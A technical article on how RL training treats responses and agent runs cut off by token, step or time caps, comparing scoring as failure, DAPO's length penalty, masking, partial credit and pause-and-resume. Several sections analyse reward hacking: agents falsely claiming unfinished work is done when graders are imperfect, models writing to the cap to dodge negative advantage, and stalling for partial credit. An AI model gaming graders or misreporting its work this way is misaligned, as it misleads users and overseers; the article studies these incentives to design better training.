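### Guessing at the last step

Suppose an agent at step K has an untested patch that is correct with probability q. If it submits, its expected reward is q. If it does anything else, the cap ends the run and the reward is zero. Submitting is therefore better whenever q is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about exams in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a correct answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing maximizes the expected score. They argue that most benchmarks are scored this way and so favour models that bluff.

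This argument explains a guess at the end of the budget, but not an early one. If more work can't make the patch worse, an agent with steps to spare does at least as well by working on and submitting at the last step. Early submission starts to pay when the agent can't count on getting that last step. One long tool output or slow command, for example, may use up the context or the time and end the run without warning. Let h be the chance that this happens before the agent can act again, and q′ the chance that the patch is right after one more step of work. Continuing is better only if

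(1 − h) q′ > q

If another test would raise an agent's chance of success from 0.40 to 0.42 but carries more than about a 5% risk of hitting the cap before the agent submits, the agent does better to submit at once.

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) analyzes the general case of choosing between algorithms. When the payoff is fixed and the cap is known, any finishing time before the cap is equally good, but when the cap is unknown, the value of finishing at time t is the probability that the cap falls later than t. If the cap is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, that value falls linearly from 1 to 0. Uncertainty about the cap is therefore enough to create a preference for speed, even without an explicit penalty for taking longer.

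### Claiming that unfinished work is done

At the end of a failed run, an agent can report that the task isn't finished or claim that it is. If the grader catches every failure, both reports earn zero reward, so they have the same advantage. Training then neither encourages nor discourages false claims.

An imperfect grader increases the incentive to claim success. If it passes a fraction f of wrong results, a claim of success has an expected reward of q + (1 − q)f, while the honest report still earns zero. Test suites miss bugs, and the survey by Yang and colleagues notes that language models used as judges tend to favour long answers and are unreliable on factually complex tasks.

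The effect can be large on tasks that the agent can't solve within the cap. Suppose all eight runs in a group fail. In seven the agent honestly reports the failure, and in one it claims success and the grader accepts the claim. The mean reward is 0.125, so the false claim has an advantage of +0.875 and each honest report has −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these to about +2.65 and −0.38. If the grader had caught the false claim, all eight advantages would have been zero, so this group's entire training signal comes from the grader's mistake.

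A trainer could instead reward honesty by giving the agent a reward of *a* for an accurate "not finished". With a perfect grader, the agent should then submit its patch as finished only if *q* is greater than *a*. Two studies of question answering tried rewards of this kind. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an expression of uncertainty received the same reward as a correct answer, and the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another.

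The size of the reward for an honest report matters even more for agents, because an agent can report "not finished" without attempting the task. In the coding example with a cap of 10, if an honest report earned 0.5, the agent would do best to report failure on the first step, since neither strategy scores above 0.40.

### Giving up

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, giving up never scores better than carrying on, because quitting earns 0 and carrying on might still succeed. A discount factor below 1 doesn't change this, because a discounted success still earns more than 0.

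A charge for each step can make quitting early the better choice. In one case that Graham and colleagues consider, a solution earns a fixed sum, each second of computing costs money, and a run that reaches the cap loses all the money spent on it. If the solver can also quit, it should continue only while the expected payoff exceeds the expected cost of continuing. Suppose an agent gains a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.01 for each step. With 20 steps left and a 15% chance of success that would take nearly all of them, continuing gains 0.15 on average and loses about 0.20, so the agent should quit. A cap makes this more common because it lowers the chance of success. If a task needs 30 more steps and only 20 are left, the agent can't succeed, and each further step only reduces its reward.

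An extra penalty for hitting the cap has a similar effect. If success scores 1, giving up scores 0 and hitting the cap scores −1, an agent that expects either to succeed or to hit the cap should continue only when its chance of success is above one half.

### Why the habit could outlast the cap

In classical reinforcement learning, an agent without a clock can't act differently as its time runs out, because moments with different amounts of time left look the same to it (state aliasing). A language model can in principle count its own turns, since Yang and colleagues define its state as the prompt plus everything generated so far. The agents in *Elastic Horizon* likewise choose each action based on the full history of actions and observations. When the cap is the same in every episode, the number of turns taken determines how many are left, so training can teach the model a deadline even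 if it is never stated.

An agent trained with a cap of 10 turns might learn to submit by turn 9, because in training only one turn remained after that. If a user later allows 30 turns and the prompt doesn't mention it, the model's input at turn 9 looks the same as it did in training, so the agent has no sign that it should continue. The Hopper robot that dived just before its time limit had an input showing the time left. A robot that had instead learned to count to 300 would still dive at step 300 in a run of 1,000.

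Training also doesn't directly shape what the agent does beyond the cap, because no run gets past turn K. That behaviour depends on earlier training and on how the model generalizes from shorter runs.

If this account is right, models should learn the most precise deadlines from step caps. Under a token cap, the model has to judge the length of its context, which is harder than counting turns. Clock time doesn't appear in the context unless a tool prints it, so a model trained with a timeout should learn at most a general tendency to hurry.

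The quick strategy may instead become the model's habit from the first step, without the model learning any deadline. Either way, the agent would stop early when it had a larger budget, but the remedies might differ. Telling an agent that it has 30 turns could correct a learned deadline but do little for a model that no longer reproduces bugs before editing. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found in *Budget Internalization* that reasoning models trained under a token cap kept their answers short when they had far more room. They say their measurements can't distinguish a learned cap from a general shift towards shorter answers.

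### When the incentive disappears

A cap that runs rarely reach adds little incentive to finish early. A cap lowers a strategy's score by the share of runs that would have succeeded after it. If the careful strategy always finishes eventually, its score falls by 0.56 with a cap of 10 steps but by only 0.04 with a cap of 30. To beat it, a quick strategy would need an accuracy above 24% with the cap of 10 and above 76% with the cap of 30, which is close to the 80% it would need with no cap.

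A cap can also be too short to teach haste, because the agent learns nothing from a group of runs that all fail. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe this with the ratio of the token cap to the average number of tokens a model needs to reach its first correct solution. In a test of a small Llama model on school maths problems, the learning signal was negligible when the ratio was below 0.8. Across their experiments, learning was most efficient at ratios between 1.5 and 2. A cap therefore teaches haste only if it stops many careful runs but still lets some quick ones succeed.

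Wachi's group also proves that, under certain assumptions, repeated training keeps shortening the time to a solution. Their reward is larger for earlier solutions, which favours speed directly, so the proof doesn't show that caps cause haste. They leave the case where the reward is simply 1 or 0 as an open problem.

A cap that is generous on average may still be tight for hard tasks. If the cap stops every run on a hard task, that task contributes no signal, and the agent learns its habits from tasks it can finish quickly. Hoos and Stützle describe a related effect in testing search algorithms, where choosing one cutoff from results averaged over many problems favors easy problems over hard ones.

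Suppose the trainer gives partial credit c to each careful run that the cap cuts off, perhaps for a correct diagnosis. With a cap of 10, the careful strategy then scores 0.24 + 0.70c and beats the quick one once c exceeds about 0.23. The credit has to depend on real progress, or agents could earn it by stalling. It also reverses the argument for guessing at the last step when a patch's chance of being right is below c, because the agent then does better to let the run time out.

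Partial-episode bootstrapping is a principled way to set this credit, c, because it uses the estimated value of continuing. If every unfinished careful run would eventually finish with 80% accuracy, c is 0.80 and the careful strategy scores 0.80, the same as without a cap.

Yang, Ma and colleagues put three problems in each response and give credit for each one the model solves before the cap. If four responses solve zero, one, two and one problems, their rewards are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and ⅓. The trainer can rank these responses, whereas all four would have scored zero if each had contained a single unfinished problem. However, extra reasoning on one problem can still lower the reward, because it may leave no room for a later one. If it raises the chance of solving the first problem by 0.2 but leaves no room for a third that the model would have solved half the time, the expected reward changes by (0.2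 − 0.5)/3, or −0.1.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) proposes checking the answer at several cutoff points and averaging the scores, with a bonus when further reasoning corrects a wrong answer and a penalty when it makes a right answer wrong. Like an unknown cap, the average favours early answers. An attempt that is right only at the last cutoff scores zero for correctness at all the earlier ones, so it earns only part of the reward.

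Varying the step cap isn't enough to stop an agent from hurrying in long episodes if it can't see the cap. Suppose three-quarters of training runs have a cap of 10 and the rest a cap of 30. The careful strategy averages 0.37 across all runs and the quick one 0.40, so an agent that can't see the cap does better by always being quick, even in the runs with 30 steps. If the prompt states the cap, the agent can be quick at 10 and careful at 30, for an average of 0.49. It then has a reason to hurry only under the short cap, where hurrying is the better choice.

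This works only if the model connects the stated number with its own behaviour. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained on such statements largely ignore a token budget in the prompt.

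## What training does with responses cut off by a token limit

A cap is easiest to study on a single long response. A model receives a maths or programming problem and reasons in text, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens, before giving its answer. If it reaches the token cap first, generation stops, usually with no answer to grade. The trainer can score the unfinished response as a failure, add a penalty that starts shortly before the cap, mask the response so that it doesn't contribute to the loss, or save it and let the model continue in a later round.

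### Scoring it as a failure

Training usually treats a response cut off before its answer as if the answer were wrong. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and its university partners, gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Its developers warn that this can penalize sound reasoning merely for being long. Other trainers use 1 and 0, which gives the same result once they subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation.

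The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of reasoning models for maths and code, splits the expected reward into two factors:

J(π) = E[ p(x) · r̄(x) ]

Here x is a problem, p(x) is the chance that the response ends before the cap, and r̄(x) is the accuracy of the responses that do. A model can raise the product p(x)r̄(x) by answering more accurately or just by finishing before the cap more often.

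The Skywork team tracked the share of responses cut off and the accuracy of finished responses while training a seven-billion-parameter model with a cap of 8K tokens. The cap cut off about 40% of responses at the start. Over the first 100 training steps, the overall score rose, mainly because this share fell sharply, while the accuracy of finished responses dropped steeply and then crept up again. The model seems to have rushed its answers, but part of the drop may come from a change in which responses finish. Hard problems tend to need long responses, so as responses get shorter, more attempts at hard problems finish and lower the average.

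A later check supports the milder reading. Training under the 8K cap cut the model's average response from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K when it had 32K available, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school maths competition, stayed about the same. Much of the lost text evidently hadn't improved accuracy on that test.

*PAEC* (2026) used a looser cap. About a tenth of responses hit it at first, and the share fell during training, which the researchers interpret as the model adapting to the cap. They acknowledge that a higher cap might have helped models that rely on longer reasoning.

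How strongly a zero reward affects the update also depends on how the trainer averages over tokens. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so every response counts equally. *DAPO* averages over all tokens together, so the responses that hit the cap always have the most weight in the batch. A cut-off response of 8,000 tokens counts ten times as much as a finished one of 800. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found that over-long responses tended to dominate the update and make it noisier.

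### A penalty that grows near the limit

With a plain zero, a response one token under the cap can earn full reward and a response one token over it earns nothing. The *DAPO* team replaced this cliff with a slope. Their *soft overlong punishment* is an extra term added to the reward for correctness:

R_length(y) = 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache

R_length(y) = ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max

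R_length(y) = −1, if |y| > L_max

Here |y| is the response length in tokens, L_max is the cap, and L_cache is the width of the penalty zone. The team set the cap at 20,480 tokens and the zone at 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384.

| Length of response | Length penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 tokens | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
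| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct response scores at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, but the length penalty can still discourage a model from checking an uncertain answer. Suppose the model has used 16,384 tokens and has a 70% chance of being right. Answering at once gives an expected reward of 0.4. If another 2,048 tokens would raise the chance to 90%, the expected reward for correctness would rise to 0.8, but the penalty would subtract 0.5, leaving 0.3, which is less than the reward for answering at once. Each extra 1,024 tokens in the penalty zone must raise the chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points to increase the expected total reward.

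The slope gives two correct responses different scores if one came closer to the cap, which a plain zero can't do. It doesn't fix the problem *DAPO* started from, because sound reasoning that runs into the cap now gets −2, the lowest score available. The penalty only makes such cases rarer by pushing responses to end sooner.

In the team's ablation, which adds one technique at a time to a GRPO baseline, the penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 38 to 41. He and colleagues ran the full *DAPO* recipe on CountDown with a three-billion-parameter model. The penalty produced the shortest responses of all the versions they compared but did not improve accuracy. They think it limited exploration. Their settings were severe. The penalty zone was 2,048 tokens wide and the cap was 3,072, so if the zone lay inside the cap, as in *DAPO*, the penalty began after only 1,024 tokens.

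### Leaving it out of the update

*DAPO* also uses *overlong filtering*, which masks every cut-off response by setting its loss to zero. With this added to plain GRPO, training became more stable and the AIME 2024 score rose from 30 to 36.

This is the best-known result in favour of masking. But according to *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training library verl, most experiments in the *DAPO* paper, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it was "somehow overlapping" with the length penalty. The library therefore doesn't implement it. So masking helped a baseline that had no other treatment for long responses, but it wasn't part of the system that reached 50.

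The six-point figure is also imprecise, since effects of this size evidently vary a good deal from one set of runs to another. In the paper, full *DAPO* scored eight points higher than the version without dynamic sampling (which discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong), but in verl's reproduction it scored only two points higher. The token-averaged loss added one point in the paper and six in the reproduction.

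Of the eight runs in the coding example, two quick runs and one careful run were right, two quick runs were wrong, and the cap cut off the other three careful runs. A trainer who masks those three out of the update still has to decide whether to count their zero rewards in the group mean.

| Treatment of the three cut-off runs | Group mean | Sum of advantages, quick | Sum of advantages, careful |
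|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | 0.375 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mask them, but keep their zeros in the mean | 0.375 | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Mask them and leave them out of the mean | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

If the truncated runs' zero rewards still count toward the mean, the five finished runs keep the advantages they had without a mask. Advantages normally sum to zero across a group, but here they sum to +1.125 because the mask removes three negative ones. The update no longer favors quick work. It reinforces both strategies, the careful one only slightly more.

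If the trainer leaves the cut-off runs' zeros out of the mean, three of the five remaining runs are correct, so each success gets an advantage of +0.4 and each failure −0.6. The careful strategy then wins clearly. This is the correct ranking for an agent that will later have more time, but it depends on an assumption about the cut-off runs. Masking gives them an advantage of zero, the same as a run that scores exactly the group mean, so the trainer in effect gives each one a score of 0.6. That score is reasonable if the runs were on their way to success, but far too generous if they were stuck in a loop.

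### The case against masking

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze objects to all masking. Users of a finished model don't filter out its overlong responses, so kalomaze argues that a trainer who does is optimizing for a situation that will never occur. Masking a response also gives the model no reason to avoid producing it, in kalomaze's view.

Consider a model with a 40% chance of being right in a group whose finished runs are right 60% of the time, where cut-off runs are masked and left out of the group mean. If the model answers, its expected advantage is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If it keeps writing until the cap, its advantage is 0. Training therefore favours writing until the cap on any problem where the model would do worse than the average finished run. If the masked runs stay in the mean as zeros, the mean in this example is 0.375, and answering is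 slightly better, with an expected advantage of +0.025. If cut-off runs score zero and are not masked, answering is always better than running out of tokens.

kalomaze also attacks the version that keeps the zeros in the mean, which is how *DAPO*'s filter works by the post's account. The cut-off response counts as a failure when the trainer computes the baseline and as a non-event when the trainer updates the model. No single score for the unfinished run is consistent with both. The post rejects verl's word "overlapping" on similar grounds, since a penalty pushes against long responses and a mask only stops looking at them.

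The post's evidence comes from Open-R1, a public project by Hugging Face. The Open-R1 team had called overlong filtering essential to stability, but then found that rewards rose in training while scores on separate tests got worse. They attributed this to small batches and reported that it went away when they raised the number of prompts per update from 32 to 128. In kalomaze's reading of their graphs, the pattern doesn't look like a simple batch-size problem. In one pair of runs, the batch of 64 deteriorated and the batch of 128 hadn't yet, but in another set, 32 deteriorated, 64 held up, and 128 seemed to be starting to deteriorate. Although kalomaze acknowledges that there were too many other differences to prove that masking was at fault, he suspects it mainly because harder problems get longer reasoning, so masking long responses removes the harder material.

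The *Skywork* team ran a controlled comparison, which Open-R1 lacks. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model under an 8K-token cap in three ways: without a mask, with a mask that kept cut-off responses in the group mean, and with a mask that excluded them from the mean.

- Without a mask, the share of cut-off responses fell and training accuracy rose.
- With cut-off responses left out of the mean, finished responses became steadily more accurate, but the model finished fewer and fewer of them, and overall training accuracy declined. The team calls this a form of reward hacking.
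- With cut-off responses kept in the mean, the results fell in between.

This is the pattern expected from the arithmetic. All three models were equally accurate when the team tested them on AIME 2024 with 32K tokens, enough for nearly every response to finish, and the unmasked model used fewer tokens. The test therefore gave no sign that the masked models had learned better reasoning and only needed more room to show it. The final Skywork recipe has no mask. However, masking many responses also shrinks the batch the model learns from, and the team suggests this may have hurt the masked model.

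### When masking helps

Other comparisons are more favorable to masking, and the size of the cap seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) re-tested popular training tricks in a common framework. It applied overlong filtering to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B with different maximum lengths. Filtering gave substantial benefits at 8K tokens, but most of them disappeared at 20K.

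With a 20K-token cap, many of the cut-off responses were repeating themselves or failing to stop, so masking them mostly removed text with little to learn from. With an 8K cap, more of them were long, coherent reasoning, and scoring these as failures would have done more harm. This suggests that masking is useful when the cap interrupts good work.

The same study found that masking can help a model learn when to stop. As the instruction-tuned model trained without a mask, endless repetition made up a growing share of its overlong responses. With the mask, this share fell and stayed low. This may be partly because the mask removes a reward for failing to stop. The study describes weaker models that state the right answer and then keep writing until the cap. The grader finds the answer and awards a 1, so without a mask, training reinforces the whole response, including the failure to stop.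 This could explain why masking helped despite the warning that masked behaviour goes uncorrected.

The evidence on length is also mixed. Liu and colleagues saw longer responses with filtering at 20K but shorter ones at 8K. In the CountDown experiment by He and colleagues, filtering produced the longest responses of any version but did not improve accuracy. Keeping the zeros in the mean could make responses longer or shorter. The mask removes the pressure against long responses, but it also gives the finished responses, which are shorter, a positive total advantage.

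He et al. got their best result by using *DAPO* without its length penalty or filter and giving each response a weight that falls with its length. The weights are scaled so that the average update stays correct, and long responses add less noise, whether or not they finished. This version reached 91.3% accuracy on CountDown, beating the versions with the filter, with the penalty and with neither. The weighting reduces the influence of a cut-off response, but the response is still scored as a failure.

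### Masking only some cut-off responses

A trainer could try to mask only the cut-off responses that contain good work, and not those that are stuck. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) does this for models that write code. Its *conditional truncation mask* can apply to a response only if the response has reached the maximum length, the grader hasn't marked it as incorrect, and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, a simple test for loops. If a response meets all three conditions, the trainer masks it with probability ρ. Unmasked responses keep their ordinary advantage, and every response stays in the group mean.

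Because the masking is random, reaching the cap is still penalized on average. In the eight-run example with ρ = 0.3, the careful strategy's expected sum is 0.625 − 0.7 × 3 × 0.375, or about −0.16, which is much better than −0.5 but still below the quick strategy's +0.5. The two sums would be equal only at a masking rate of about 89%.

Li and colleagues found that masking a larger share of eligible responses made response length grow faster and settle closer to the cap. Masking only 30% of them made length grow about as fast as masking all of them. More masking also made diversity fall sooner and settle at a lower level. The researchers measured diversity as the share of distinct four-token sequences across eight answers to the same problem.

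Test performance typically rose to a peak, then fell and levelled off. With less masking, the model took longer to reach its first peak but peaked higher. The conditional mask was more stable than either extreme and avoided the rapid decline that followed complete masking.

The full method also includes a rule for choosing the sampling temperature, so its benchmark results don't isolate the mask's effect. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained using the full method with a 4K-token cap scored 23.3%, against 20.4% for the team's DAPO baseline. With 8K tokens at test time, the full method rose to 24.0% and the baseline stayed at 20.4%. For a four-billion-parameter model, the lead over the baseline grew from 1.8 to 2.4 points when the test budget doubled. These results are consistent with the mask preserving some ability to use extra tokens, but the differences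 are small.

### Estimating the rest of the response

Masks and penalties score an unfinished response by rule. Partial-episode bootstrapping instead estimates the reward the rest of the response would have earned, so it needs a method with a value function, such as PPO. *T2SPO* (2026), a training method for agents that act over many turns, keeps this classical approach in its PPO version.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to long reasoning. The method generates responses of up to 24K tokens in windows of 8K. After each window, the trainer updates the model on the new tokens, whether or not the response has ended. New problems then replace finished responses, while unfinished responses continue in the next round.

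The difficulty is to compute an advantage for a token when the outcome is still unknown. PPO starts from the change in predicted value at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage is a weighted sum of these changes from token t up to the end of the window, at token l − 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + … + (γλ)ˡ⁻ᵗ⁻¹δₗ₋₁

With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, as in the experiments, a change in the predicted chance of success 20 tokens ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A token in the middle of a window therefore gets credit mainly for changes over the next few dozen tokens, and this credit can be calculated before the response reaches its final answer.

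At the last token of the window, V(sₗ) is missing because the next state doesn't exist yet. Fan and colleagues assume that one more token would hardly change the prediction, so they set V(sₗ) = V(sₗ₋₁), which makes the last change in value zero. If they had treated the cutoff as a true ending, V(sₗ) would have been zero, and a response with a predicted 60% chance of success would have received an advantage of −0.6 at its last token. With λ = 0.95, this error would shrink to about −0.36 ten tokens earlier and almost nothing a hundred tokens earlier. In GRPO, by contrast, a cut-off response's negative advantage applies in full to every token.

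The value network learns only from finished responses and their actual rewards, so errors in its value estimates at a cutoff don't spread through its training the way they can in classical bootstrapping. The researchers can also drop the last few tokens of an unfinished window from the update, since their advantages are the noisiest.

The method scored 62 on AIME 2024, while *DAPO* scored 50 with the same base model. It matched ordinary PPO with 20K-token responses in 60% less time. Responses ended up longer than under ordinary PPO, so updating on 8K windows didn't teach the model to finish within 8K.

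The correction covers only the window, not the 24K maximum. A response that reaches the maximum without an answer earns 0, and the value network learns from such outcomes, so it predicts the chance of success within 24K tokens. A promising line of reasoning at token 23,000 will get a low value because few tokens remain, even if it would succeed with more. Full partial-episode bootstrapping would need an estimate of success without the cap, but the network is never trained on responses that continue past it.

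### Pausing and resuming

A trainer can also keep an unfinished response and wait to score it until it ends. *APRIL* (2025), a scheduling method for this kind of training, traces the term for this, *partial rollout*, to the technical report for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi k1.5's training system limits how much the model generates in one round, stores unfinished responses in a buffer and resumes them in a later round. This made training with 128K tokens of context practical.

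*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed recipe. It divides a maximum of 128K tokens into eight segments of 16K. A response that ends goes into the training pool immediately. One that has used up its segment but not the full 128K resumes in the next round, alongside new problems. Segmenting made training faster. With a 64K maximum, a training step took 1,240 seconds with one segment, 774 with two and 601 with four.

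A response generated in segments can come from several versions of the model, because the model is updated between segments. Trainers usually correct for this with an *importance ratio*, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. PPO-style methods then clip ratios that are too far from 1, which limits the influence of those tokens.

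Du and colleagues compared using the exact ratio for each segment with a shortcut that treats the whole response as the current model's work, which makes every ratio 1. The shortcut did better at 4K, 32K and 64K, and at 4K its training curves nearly coincided with those of unsegmented training. The researchers suggest that clipping was discarding useful variety. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a stricter approach for a scientific model with a similar pause-and-resume system. The model's developers record which version of the model wrote each token and with what probability, then clip or mask the tokens that have drifted too far.

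Pausing also delays training on long responses. If responses to a batch of problems start in round one and pause every 16K tokens, a 10K-token response enters training in round one and a 100K-token response in round seven. The first updates therefore use only short responses, which probably come from easier problems. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) identifies this shift in difficulty as a flaw of *APRIL*'s approach. The report's method assigns each group of problems to a fixed training round and holds the update until the group's longest response is complete. Processors that would otherwise sit idle during the wait start on responses for later rounds.

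Pausing removes the need to choose a score at the end of each segment, and because the final reward reflects the whole response, the model has no incentive to finish by 16K tokens. A response in *UloRL* that hasn't ended by 128K still goes into the training pool cut off, and the trainer must again decide how to treat it, but far fewer responses get that far. In an example batch from Du and colleagues, 80% of responses end within 64K, so a cap there would cut off one in five. Their 30-billion-parameter model, trained with the 128K maximum, improved from 70.9% to 85.1% on AIME 2025, although the training recipe included changes besides segmentation.

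## What training does with agent runs cut off by step, context or time limits

A coding run that hits a cap leaves something to grade, unlike most cut-off maths responses. The agent's edits are still in the repository, so a trainer can test them even if the agent never submitted them. They may be half a patch that breaks the program, or a finished fix that the agent was still checking. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a report on an open-source coding agent, found that 24.3% of cut-off runs had already fixed the bug. Early in training, about 20% of runs hit a cap, so roughly one run in twenty contained a working but unsubmitted fix. The researchers think that the agent either lacked confidence and kept re-checking its work, or wrote overly strict tests that kept it from submitting.

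The edits from one run can also affect the next. *FC-SWE* gives an agent a second attempt after a failure, but first restores the repository to its original state so that temporary files, running processes and tool state don't carry over.

Agent runs also face more kinds of limit, and some have little to do with the agent's choices. Zhang and colleagues set a generous timeout of two and a half hours for their *VSearcher* agent because running many agents in parallel can slow each one down. Song's team treats infrastructure failures separately from caps, and masks any run whose container (the isolated environment the agent works in) fails to start. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific code, likewise separates infrastructure timeouts from runs that used up their budget.

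A run can also be cut off for being slower than others, even if it hasn't reached a fixed limit. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train an agent that works in a Linux terminal. They start more runs than they need, keep the ones that finish first and cancel the rest. The update excludes cancelled runs, so the training data contain fewer slow runs than the agent would naturally produce.

### Compact filtering

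*DeepSWE* (2025), Together AI's announcement of a coding agent built with the Agentica project, extended *DAPO*'s overlong filtering to agents as *compact filtering*, which masks every run that reaches the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout.

The developers tested the filter on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the 32-billion-parameter one they released. They report that it prevented or delayed a collapse in training reward. Their evidence is a pair of training curves. They don't give benchmark scores with and without the filter, or say how many runs it removed.

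Their argument for the filter concerns runs that pass the tests. An agent may write a correct patch in its first ten steps without knowing it, then edit random files until it hits the cap. If the tests still pass, training without the filter rewards the whole run, including the aimless edits. As this behaviour accumulates, training collapses. If only deliberate submissions earn a reward, the agent has a reason to test its patch until it is confident enough to submit.

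This argument implies that the unfiltered version graded the code as it stood at the cap and could award it full marks. The filter would then have removed undeserved rewards as well as undeserved penalties, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two effects mattered more. This comparison also differs from those with long single responses, where the alternative to masking was nearly always a failing score.

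With the filter on, the average number of steps rose during training while the average response length fell, so the agent wrote much less per step. The developers credit the filter with this shift from long thinking within a step to reasoning across many steps. But they show the trend only for a run with the filter, so the cause could be something else. For example, all steps share one context, so an agent that writes less per step can take more steps before the context runs out. The trained agent often used about 2,000 tokens to work out the cause of a bug but only 100 to 200 on simple steps such as searching a file.

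### Half credit for unsubmitted work

Song and colleagues tried the same kind of masking on their own agent. The reward fell continuously and training eventually collapsed. They replaced the mask with a *forced submission*: when a run hits a cap, the trainer takes the patch from the current state of the repository and tests it. The reward is

R = r, if the agent submitted the patch itself

R = 0.5 · r, if a step cap, token cap or timeout ended the run

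where r is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. These runs stay in the update.

In the eight-run example, suppose one of the three careful runs that the cap cut off had a working patch in its repository. If that run gets half credit, the group mean rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. The advantages then sum to +0.25 for the quick strategy and −0.25 for the careful one, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 when every cut-off run scores zero. Half credit therefore weakens the push towards quick work but doesn't remove it, while full credit would bring both sums to zero.

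The agent also still has a reason to submit. If its patch is correct with probability q, its expected reward is q if it submits and q/2 if the run times out. On the last turn, more work is worthwhile only if it would more than double the chance of success.

Half credit partly addresses the objection about accidental successes. Song and colleagues sample four runs per task and compare each with the average of the other three. A forced success, in which the run found the fix but didn't submit it, gets an advantage of +0.5 if the other three failed and −0.5 if all three submitted correct patches. The update therefore reinforces this behaviour on hard tasks and discourages it on easy ones.

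Training was stable with this reward. The average reward started at 0.35 and rose to a plateau, and the number of turns per run gradually increased. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, declined steadily but didn't collapse. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the agent solved 61.4% of tasks, up from 57.8% before reinforcement learning.

The trained agent also used more of its turn budget, averaging about 111 turns on the benchmark under a cap of 150, compared with 94 before reinforcement learning. Its runs were most often 120 to 140 turns long. Song's team attributes the extra turns to more testing and editing, and the agent did use the tools for both more often. But rewarding unsubmitted work could also have led to the increase by weakening the agent's habit of stopping. The higher benchmark score suggests that at least some of the extra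 work was useful.

### Why the two results might differ

Both projects trained coding agents of about the same size with similar versions of GRPO, but much else differed.

| | Together AI, *DeepSWE* | Song and colleagues, *SWE-Master* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-32B (Qwen3-14B for the filter test) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Supervised stage | None | About 60,000 examples from stronger models |
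| Practice tasks | 4,500 from R2E-Gym | A mixture of R2E-Gym, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench |
| Runs per task | 8 | 4 |
| Step and context caps | 100 steps and 64K tokens (at evaluation) | 150 turns and 108K tokens (in training) |
| Timeout in training | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Share of runs cut off | Not reported | About 20% early in training |

Song and colleagues point to the starting model and the difficulty of the data. Their agent first learned to imitate stronger models' long runs on varied tasks, whereas *DeepSWE* went straight to reinforcement learning, on a set of tasks they consider simpler.

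*DeepSWE* reports two failed experiments that fit this explanation. In the first, four models had supervised training on runs by Claude models before reinforcement learning, and none had improved after 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. In the second, training on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith brought limited gains, often because every attempt at a task failed. *DeepSWE* does not attribute either result to the filter.

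The share of cut-off runs could matter more than the supervised stage. Song's agent got into loops of writing tests and revising its patch without submitting, and masking leaves such loops uncorrected. If the *DeepSWE* agent rarely got into them, masking would have done it little harm. However, Song and colleagues link longer runs to their own method, not to the mask, so the collapse doesn't look like a simple drift towards the step cap.

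The timeouts may also have contributed. *DeepSWE* ran 512 containers at once and reports overloading the software that managed them until it crashed. Its timeout was 20 minutes, so some of the runs that the filter removed may have timed out because the machines were slow. Masking those runs makes sense under either theory. Song's team had a much longer timeout and already masked container failures.

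The two teams also compared masking with different alternatives. The *DeepSWE* test seems to have compared it with full credit for a patch that passes at the cap, while Song and colleagues compared it with half credit. Both results could be right if full credit teaches agents not to bother submitting and half credit doesn't. Nobody has compared masking, full credit and half credit on the same agent.

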